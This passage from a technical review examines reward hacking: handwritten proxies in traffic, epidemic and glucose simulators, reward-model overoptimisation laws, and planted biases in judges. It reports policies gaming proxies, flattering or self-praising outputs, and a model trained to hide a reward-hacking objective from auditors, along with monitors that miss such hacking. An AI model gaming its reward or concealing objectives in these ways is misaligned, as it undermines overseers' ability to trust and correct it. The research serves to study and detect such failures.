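The loss is small in this case because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable (formally, for any utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then pushes utility below any given level, however well the designer chose the attributes to include.

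Pan and colleagues' environments do not obviously meet these demanding conditions. The epidemic rules have only five stages, which limits how much political cost a policy can incur in a simulation of fixed length. The Riverraid proxy with the shooting penalty suggests that a proxy can leave out an attribute without harming it when the attributes don't compete. This proxy rewards the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and their scores rose because the plane earns points for passing checkpoints. Surviving longer did not use up anything needed to score points.

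Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem goes away if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, since any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to require when the set of attributes is large and unknown. As an alternative, they propose that the person keep revising the proxy, which works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

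### The wrong measure

Using mean velocity in place of commute time is the clearest ontological error of the nine. With small networks, the autonomous car on the ramp merged and slightly slowed the highway traffic, but with larger networks it stopped on the ramp and stayed there. The far more numerous highway cars no longer had to slow down, so mean velocity rose. Mean commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

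In an invented example, ten cars each have 1,000 metres to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. Mean velocity rises from 20 to (9 × 25 + 0) / 10 = 22.5, although one car never arrives. The nine cars save a total of 90 seconds, but the stopped car's delay cancels that saving once it has been on the road for 140 seconds. After an hour, the mean time on the road is 396 seconds, compared with 50 if the car had merged.

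Over a fixed distance d, a car travelling at speed v takes d/v to commute. The average of d/v over the cars is at least d divided by their average velocity, and the two are equal when all the cars drive at the same speed. Mean velocity is thus a good measure of commute time when speeds are similar, but a very bad one when any car's speed approaches zero.

This error can reasonably be classified as extremal, because the relation between the measures holds in flowing traffic and fails when a car blocks the ramp. It can also be classified as causal, because of how the ramp came to be blocked. On ordinary roads, velocity is high because traffic is flowing well, but the policy raised velocity by stopping a car on the ramp, which left that car's passengers worse off. The problem required this intervention. Choosing the fastest day from a record of human driving would not have caused it, because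 human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp indefinitely. The error is not metric manipulation, since every recorded speed was correct and protecting the speedometers would change nothing. The extremal label seems more useful to a designer because it points to the remedy of checking the measure on traffic that includes blocked ramps.

Pan and colleagues also asked whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy is poor from the start. In four environments, they ran each policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward, once very early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high, and reward hacking still occurred. Only the velocity proxy had a negative correlation.

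In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found a positive correlation for the same proxy. They measured it while the autonomous cars followed a standard model of human driving, and they compared rewards for individual states and actions rather than whole runs. The two results don't conflict, because a proxy's correlation with the true reward depends on how the cars behave, and velocity tracks commute time well when they drive as people normally do.

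The glucose proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk, which the policy minimises. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient who cannot afford the safest option. Using prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, Pan and colleagues found that larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many doctors would call that a success. Health risk is a different goal from cost more than a bad measure of it. Either could serve as the true reward, and later researchers swapped them.

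### Too narrow a scope

Pan and colleagues illustrate scope errors with a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Suppose drivers lose 100 hours a day on the highways and 50 on local streets. If the city closes some on-ramps and the losses become 70 and 100 hours, the proxy improves by 30 hours but the total delay increases by 20.

This failure is mainly causal. On an ordinary day, delay on both roads depends on how many people are driving, so highway delay is a fair guide to total delay. Moving cars from one road to the other breaks that link. The harm then occurs on the road nobody measures, so more precise highway data would not reveal it. A test suite that checks a program on only some of its possible inputs has the same weakness.

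The evidence on scope is thin because it comes from only one of the nine proxies. According to the table, that proxy measures velocity near the merge, while the objective is commute time. It therefore seems to combine a narrow scope with the wrong measure, and measuring velocity was enough to cause harm even without the narrow scope.

### Proxies at a chosen distance

Instead of inventing plausible mistakes, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated errors of a chosen size. They drew two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁, treated R₀ as the true reward, and mixed them to make proxies:

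proxy = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁, with t between 0 and 1.

They measured the distance between a proxy and the true reward as an angle, after removing differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies. The angle is zero exactly when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order. The removed differences include extra points like those in the cleaning-gridworld study, where the agent earns them for moving in useful directions. The formula for these points provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so they don't add a second, unplanned error.

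Karwowski and colleagues tried this on grids, random environments and branching trees. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. They explain the fall geometrically, which a small invented example can illustrate. An episode lasts three steps. A visit to room X takes two steps and a visit to room Y takes one. The true reward gives one point per visit to X, but the proxy gives one point per visit to either room. Visit counts are averages over many episodes, so they can take any value that fits the time available.

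| Stage of training | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the time in use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fully optimised | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

While the policy has time to spare, it can add visits to both rooms, which raises both rewards. Once the time runs out, it can raise the proxy only by giving up a visit to X for two visits to Y. In general, the possible visit frequencies form a flat-sided solid, and each reward increases steadily in its own direction across it. If the angle between those directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the solid. To raise the proxy further, the policy has to move along the face, which may lower the true reward. Wrong weights also lead to trade-offs once the easy improvements have run out.

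A developer who knows an upper limit on the angle can use it to stop training in time. The stopping rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The 19.3% and Pan and colleagues' five out of nine are not comparable. The 19.3% is the frequency of falls of any size among random mixtures, while the five out of nine is a count among errors that researchers selected because they seemed realistic. Random mixtures let the experimenter vary the size of the error while holding everything else constant, but they lack the plausibility of a handwritten proxy such as mean velocity, which a traffic engineer chooses because it looks right in all the traffic the engineer has seen.

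### What later researchers did with the environments

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. They reused the traffic-merging, epidemic and glucose environments, but in the glucose environment they made health the true reward and treatment cost the proxy. They trained each policy five times and reported the median true reward, in thousands for the traffic and glucose environments.

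| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy did far worse than not training at all. That comparison is a stricter test than Pan and colleagues', who checked whether true reward fell as networks grew but not whether it ended up below that of an ordinary driver or doctor.

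Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. (It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of how many times more frequent each has become, minus one.) With gains in standard deviations, and provided the new policy does nothing the base policy never does,

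gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than before, as one would expect of an extremal error.

Policies trained with a penalty for moving away from the base policy's states and actions beat the base policy in all three environments. A penalty that compared only the choice of action in each state, as developers commonly use for language models, gave no real improvement in the epidemic or glucose environments. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with detectors that compared a policy's actions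 with those of a trusted policy. With the velocity proxy, one detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to fix the proxies. They used the same three environments and a gridworld, again with health as the true reward in the glucose environment. Their method keeps the handwritten proxy and learns a correction to add to it. It repeatedly trains a policy on the current proxy, collects preferences between that policy's runs and a reference policy's, and updates the correction, mostly by lowering rewards that were too high.

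With the number of preferences allowed, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. Comparing the exploiting policy with a reference policy was important. A rival method that also corrected the proxy, but chose comparisons by how uncertain the model was about them, did not collect enough useful information even from a large set of preferences. So labels help with these errors when the labels cover the behaviour that training produces, which is further evidence that the errors are largely extremal.

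In the glucose environment, however, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the true reward deteriorate again. The preferences also came from a formula that used the true reward, with some randomness, because so many expert comparisons would have been too expensive. Real raters would have to notice the stopped car on the ramp and understand why it matters.

### An error nobody wrote

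Some of the Riverraid agents with the shooting penalty found a bug in the simulator that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The stationary plane couldn't crash and had no need to shoot, so it earned a high proxy reward, but it passed no checkpoints. Pan and colleagues mark this proxy as harmless because larger networks generally did better on the true reward too, but individual agents still hacked it.

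The proxy correctly recorded that the plane had survived without shooting, and the game score would have correctly recorded that it made no progress, so neither reward function had a bug. The mistake was assuming that a plane has to fly to survive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals, which are fixed by changing the reward, from flawed environments, which are fixed by changing the environment. It also calls the boundary fuzzy, and it is fuzzy here because either repairing the simulator or rewarding progress along the river would have removed the exploit.

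Of the four mechanisms, the frozen plane fits the extremal one, because survival and score go together only while the plane is moving. It is also adversarial in the broad sense, because training led the agents to a state in which the proxy gave a worthless run a high score. Nothing suggests that the agents had goals of their own. Unlike the other errors in these environments, this one was not in any formula the researchers had written, and they learned of it only because some agents used it.

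## Reward models trained on labels from another reward model

Nearly all the errors in a learned reward model are like the frozen plane in Riverraid, in that nobody wrote them into a formula. The model is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can find its errors by reading the parameters. Gao and colleagues measured the errors against a gold reward model, because detecting small effects at many points along each curve would have taken a very large and expensive set of human ratings.

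### The gold-model design

The experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers take a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. This is the gold model, and its score is the true reward.
2. A starting policy, already trained on human demonstrations, writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
3. The gold model scores both responses, and the researchers record the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collect 100,000 such comparisons and set aside a tenth for testing.
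4. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learn from the other 90,000. They receive only the preferences, never the gold scores.
5. The researchers optimise a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and track the gold score of its outputs.

All the models share the GPT-3 architecture. The reward models differ from the policies only in an added output that produces a score.

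One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answers a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest among n samples.

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On one prompt, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 replaced the right answer with a wrong one that the proxy scored far higher. The gold score later recovered, so results on single prompts are erratic. Gao and colleagues' laws describe averages over many prompts.

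### Two laws and their peaks

The laws use the distance d = √KL. The square root makes d behave like an ordinary distance. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations, for example, gives a KL of δ²/2, so d grows in proportion to the shift. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the average gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

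The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the curve rise more steeply, and a larger β makes it bend down sooner.

For best-of-n, R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where R peaks at α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d). Its slope, α − β ln d − β, reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1. At that distance the term in parentheses equals β, so R = βd.

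Here are both peaks with invented coefficients.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 2.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 5 | e³ ≈ 20 |

With best-of-n, reaching a KL of 6.25 takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The whole gain is lost at a KL of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples, so nobody using best-of-n would get that far. Reinforcement learning can reach a KL that high because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its peak is also much more sensitive to β than the best-of-n peak. If β falls by a quarter, to 0.15, the best-of-n peak rises by a third, to 1.67, while the reinforcement-learning peak doubles to 3.0.

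The best-of-n law is better supported than the reinforcement-learning law. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with at most 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning form because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and they note that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Neither law comes from a theory of how reward models fail. Gao and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

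The researchers also tested the standard KL penalty. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their training settings.

### Larger proxies, more labels and larger policies

With the number of labels fixed, larger proxies did better. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as proxies grew, so the true reward peaked higher and further from the initial policy.

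With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Training for more passes over the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Prediction loss, which is ln 2 (about 0.693) for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Above the 2,000 threshold, every proxy improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

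Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score. Pan and colleagues had found that larger policy networks often exploited handwritten proxies more. The results may differ because both of Gao and colleagues' policies, unlike Pan and colleagues' policies, had already learned to imitate human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger policy may have been better at imitation without searching harder for high proxy scores. They tested only two policy sizes, so the evidence is weak either way.

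### Which errors the design produces

Because the labels always agree with the gold scores, the proxy's errors can only arise in learning from them. They have three sources:

- **Too few labels.** Many different scoring rules agree with a few thousand comparisons, and the proxy may learn the wrong one.
- **Too small a model.** A proxy with 3 million parameters may be unable to represent the judgements of a model two thousand times its size, however many labels it gets.
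- **Inputs unlike the training data.** The comparisons cover what the starting policy ordinarily writes. The best of 60,000 samples is a response that the starting policy would rarely produce, and the 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 responses spread over many prompts.

The experiments vary label count and proxy size separately, and d indicates how far the policy has moved towards unfamiliar text.

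Noiseless labels also discard the size of the difference between gold scores. A response that wins by 0.01 points gets the same label as one that wins by 3, so any rescaling of the gold scores that preserved their order would have produced identical data. This does not matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of responses to one prompt, but reinforcement learning also depends on how large the differences are.

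### Which kind of Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues use the four mechanisms to interpret their coefficients. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they take the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional error. If the proxy rose by 1.5 points per unit of d and α were 1, a third of the apparent gain would come from selecting for noise. Under the formula for normal noise, the error variance would then be half the variance of the true reward.

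"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extremal error. Its example is a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. The drop in β for larger proxies would then mean that they score unfamiliar text more accurately.

The extremal reading is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it, because the gold score can also fall when the proxy's errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated best-of-n with normally distributed errors of this sort. The true reward rose and then fell clearly in four of six cases. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations and left the selected outputs worse than random ones. In one failing case the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. The proxy in these simulations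 does not change between ordinary and extreme outputs. Retraining the proxy on the optimised policy's own outputs would test the extremal reading more directly, but Gao and colleagues analysed this only by calculation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests that causal error should look like regressional error in its data. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a proxy learns to reward length. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better, which looks the same on a plot as selecting for noise. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's rule that pure selection, as in best-of-n, cannot produce a causal failure. Reinforcement learning also intervenes, since it can teach the policy to pad its answers, but the experiment does not separately measure padding.

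Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture adversarial error, because they thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They made that judgement in 2022 about GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so it is not evidence about later systems. They thought models might well become capable of such strategies, and warned that their scaling laws could then break down. Their statement also applies only to adversarial error in the strict sense. In the broad sense, their experiments contain plenty of it. The tornado answer, for example, came from a search that found text the proxy scored wrongly.

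### Errors that the gold model shares

The riddle also shows a fault in the gold model, which scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold model's scores are the true reward by definition, so the pothole answer counts as an improvement, and a proxy that learned the same preference would appear to have made no mistake. Some of the gold model's errors come from the human ratings it was trained on, and others may come from the architecture and pretraining it shares with the proxies.

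Errors that the two models share cancel out. Let U be the real quality of an output, c an error common to both models, and g and p the errors peculiar to the gold model and the proxy. Then

gold − proxy = (U + c + g) − (U + c + p) = g − p.

If the gold and proxy reward models both overrate confident answers by 2 points, optimisation may replace a hesitant answer of quality 5 with a confident one of quality 4. If neither model has any other error, both scores then rise from 5 to 6, and the experimenter sees an improvement and no gap between the scores, even though quality fell.

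Gao and colleagues say that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not carry over to real training. A reward model trained on human labels probably has less in common with its raters than one GPT-3 reward model has with another. If so, the gap they measured between proxy and true reward is likely to be smaller than the gap in real training.

### Noisy labels

Noiseless labels are unrealistic because human raters often disagree with one another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60 to 75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they flipped a quarter of the labels in half of their conditions.

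If raters each independently mislabel 25% of comparisons, any two of them agree 62.5% of the time rather than 75%, because they agree when both are right (0.75²) or both are wrong (0.25²). Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore simulates raters whose agreement is near the bottom of the realistic range. Random flips also mislabel obvious and close comparisons equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the worse of two responses 48% of the time if the scores differed by 0.1, but only 5% of the time if they differed by 3.

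The researchers mainly wanted to test a remedy. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring output and the order of the data. They then optimised against the lowest of the five scores, the average, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the lowest score and the penalised average prevented any fall in the gold score, with or without flipped labels. The plain average did not prevent a fall when a quarter of the labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised average also needed a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

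All five proxies learned from the same labels, including the same wrong ones, so a mistake that the labels forced on all of them would have remained even in the lowest of their scores. Since the lowest score stayed reliable under optimisation, the errors that best-of-n had exploited in single proxies probably came mostly from random differences between training seeds. An ensemble does not protect against mistakes that raters make consistently, because every member learns them, and randomly flipping labels does not simulate such mistakes.

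### A larger gold model and a revised law

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published a version of the experiment in which the gold model and the proxies come from different families. The gold model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Nvidia adapted, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Errors that both would have had if they shared a pretraining run should therefore show up in the gap between gold and proxy scores, though similar training text may still give them some of the same errors.

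The researchers asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of labels. Gao and colleagues had varied that number without finding a clean law. A Qwen3 policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300,000 separate pairs. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score.

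For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, a curve in √M explained 80%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. Statistical tests could not separate √log M from log M for this proxy, but with noiseless labels they favoured √log M for the two larger proxies.

The researchers also replaced the noiseless labels with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The law still held, with a slightly looser fit. This suggests that the law is robust to independent noise concentrated in close comparisons, but the experiment did not test biases that raters share.

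Gao and colleagues' formulas describe the whole rise and fall for one proxy. The revised law predicts how high the peak can be for a given number of labels, but does not describe the fall after it. The recommendation based on this law is to let KL grow only in proportion to log M.

The results also cast doubt on the threshold of 2,000 comparisons, because the new curve fits well from 600 comparisons upward without one. Gao and colleagues had already suspected that part of their finding was an artefact, since other internal results suggested that larger proxies start learning from fewer labels. Modern base models may also need fewer examples than GPT-3 models did.

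Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling. They also reweighted sampled responses to favour high proxy scores, as an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They trained no policies, and leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### Checks without a gold model

According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation used synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and cannot supply scores during training. The paper adds a test without a gold model. It trains policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to a public preference dataset, compares checkpoints from different stages of training with one another, and converts their win rates into Elo ratings. These ratings can show whether later checkpoints beat earlier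 ones, but their accuracy is limited by that of the judge who picks the winners.

Tasks with verifiable answers offer a firmer check. The true reward is whether the answer is correct, and the proxies can be public reward models trained on real preference data. The measured gap between proxy and true reward then includes errors in that data as well as errors in learning from it.

Gui and colleagues compared 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming), using 32 stored responses per prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they checked whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. It was in six combinations, all in programming. Only one of the six showed a clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at two samples and dropping by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three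 others did worse than random choice from the second sample onward. One of those three used Nemotron-340B, which is over a hundred times larger than Gao and colleagues' largest proxy, so size alone does not make a reward model safe to optimise.

The top-scoring responses are worth examining separately because best-of-n rarely selects any others. With 64 samples, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore have high average accuracy and still fail when used to select responses. In these data, though, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the special test did.

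Failures were rare, but the optimisation was also mild. Choosing the best of 32 responses corresponds to a KL of only 2.5, compared with 10 in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada used six public reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased.

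Their explanation is a race between the best correct answer and the best wrong one. Among n normally distributed scores, the highest lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ and a larger standard deviation σ₂, the wrong ones catch up at about

n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation σ₁ of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0. If σ₂, the standard deviation for wrong answers, is 1.5, the wrong answers catch up after about 7 samples. If it is 1.3, they catch up after about 260. If it is 1.1, they need about 5 × 10²¹ samples, too many for any experiment to detect the problem. Differences in spread could explain why Yano and colleagues saw declines in settings where 32 samples might have shown only improvement.

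These checks confirm that the rise and fall is not limited to gold models, but not that the reinforcement-learning law holds, because both studies only select among responses from a fixed policy. Training can move a policy toward text that the fixed policy would almost never produce, so it could reach errors that even 10,000 samples would miss.

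## Biases planted on purpose in a reward model or judge

Checking answers against known solutions can show that a reward model overrates some wrong answers, but not which feature of those answers caused the high scores. A reward model can respond to length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues point out in *BIASREDUCER* (2026) that the importance of each varies between datasets.

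The features also vary together. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for model and prompt. If a policy's answers become both shorter and more flattering during training, it is hard to tell which change the reward model was rewarding.

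Some researchers avoid this problem by adding a bias of their own to the reward model or judge. They know which feature raises the reward and by how much, so they can subtract the extra reward to see what the policy would have scored without it.

### A judge with a bonus for one feature

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed of this kind called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against a rubric, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge checks whether the response contains a chosen feature. The policy trains on

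proxy reward = clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α sets the size of the bonus. The clean score serves as the true reward. The main experiments set α to 0.5, so a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.5 earns as much as a perfect one if it also contains the feature.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and both judges ran on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues used two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instructions that constrain the answer) and HealthBench (medical questions), and planted one of four biases in each run:

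- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Format:** a particular structure, such as a response in three labelled parts.
- **Tone:** blessings and other warm closing phrases.
- **Self-praise:** statements that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

Six of the eight combinations produced reward hacking, meaning the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench.

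| Prompts and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, none | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, none | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

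The last column gives scores on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and on HealthBench for the others. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three biases on VerInstruct left the model with a lower score than it started with, but on HealthBench only self-praise did. With the lexical and tone biases, the model still improved on HealthBench, but less than it would have without them. Going by these scores, those two runs would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the new policy to do worse than the base policy.

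Evaluating with a different language-model judge would have hidden some of the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned patterns that the Arena-Hard judge favors.

### When the policy finds the bias

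The average gap between proxy reward and clean score in a batch of outputs is α times the share of outputs with the feature. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means a fifth of the outputs have it. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap passed one threshold and the feature's share of the highest-scoring outputs reached another. They tried 12 combinations, with gap thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and share thresholds from 15 to 30%, and took the step that came up most often. The clean score can still be rising when both conditions are met, so the onset marks the spread of the feature and not necessarily the beginning of harm.

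The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the differences with an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (10/90) / (17/83), or about 0.54. When the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in successful answers, so training on the task also reinforces the feature, and the policy finds the bonus sooner.

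Within each set of prompts, the onsets follow this order exactly, but each set has only three runs. The runs with other values of α weaken the evidence for the relationship. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship also held there. Yet at both values the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench and a much later onset. At 0.3, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.79 and the onsets were steps 316 and 133, respectively. The two runs used different prompts, which may account for the reversal, but the odds ratio clearly isn't the only influence.

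How often the feature appears also matters. GRPO reinforces differences within a group of responses, so it can't reinforce a feature that none of them has. In a made-up example with eight responses per group, 8% of groups include the feature if 1% of responses contain it, and 57% do if 10% of responses contain it. Wang and colleagues think rarity explains why the two runs showed no hacking, and that hacking might have appeared with longer training.

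Once the policy has found a bias, how fast it spreads seems to depend on how hard the feature is to produce. The lexical feature on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 steps. The format feature on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing α between 0.3 and 1.0 made almost no difference. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format feature 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

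Knowing when reward hacking began also makes it possible to grade methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without seeing the clean scores or the planted bonus. Its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six. But all six runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure false alarms.

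### Planting the bias in the policy

Marks and colleagues' 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* also uses planted biases to grade detection, but it puts them in the policy. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers trained a language model on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, however inappropriate, and that they penalise nullable types in the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. Teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and three of the four found the hidden reward-hacking objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026).

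Because the 52 biases are documented, later researchers can use the same model to test new tools. *Diff Mining* identifies words that fine-tuning has made more likely, and for this model it found words including "chocolate" and "Kotlin". With an ordinary model, nobody could tell whether such words were signs of a hidden objective or noise.

This experiment comes closer than CHERRL to adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense, because the model has an objective and conceals it. But the researchers installed that objective directly, so the experiment tests whether auditors can find such an objective and leaves open whether training on a biased reward would create one.

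Later studies have planted a wider range of behaviours. *AuditBench* plants them in a set of models and varies how readily each model reveals its behaviour under direct questioning, because a model that reveals it freely is too easy to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical questions and had an auditing agent try to identify them in 163 models where the planting had worked. How well a model met the researchers' checks on the quality of the planting predicted how much the audit tools revealed. An auditing method's success rate therefore depends partly on how the bias was planted, so it may not show how well the method would find biases that arise in ordinary training.

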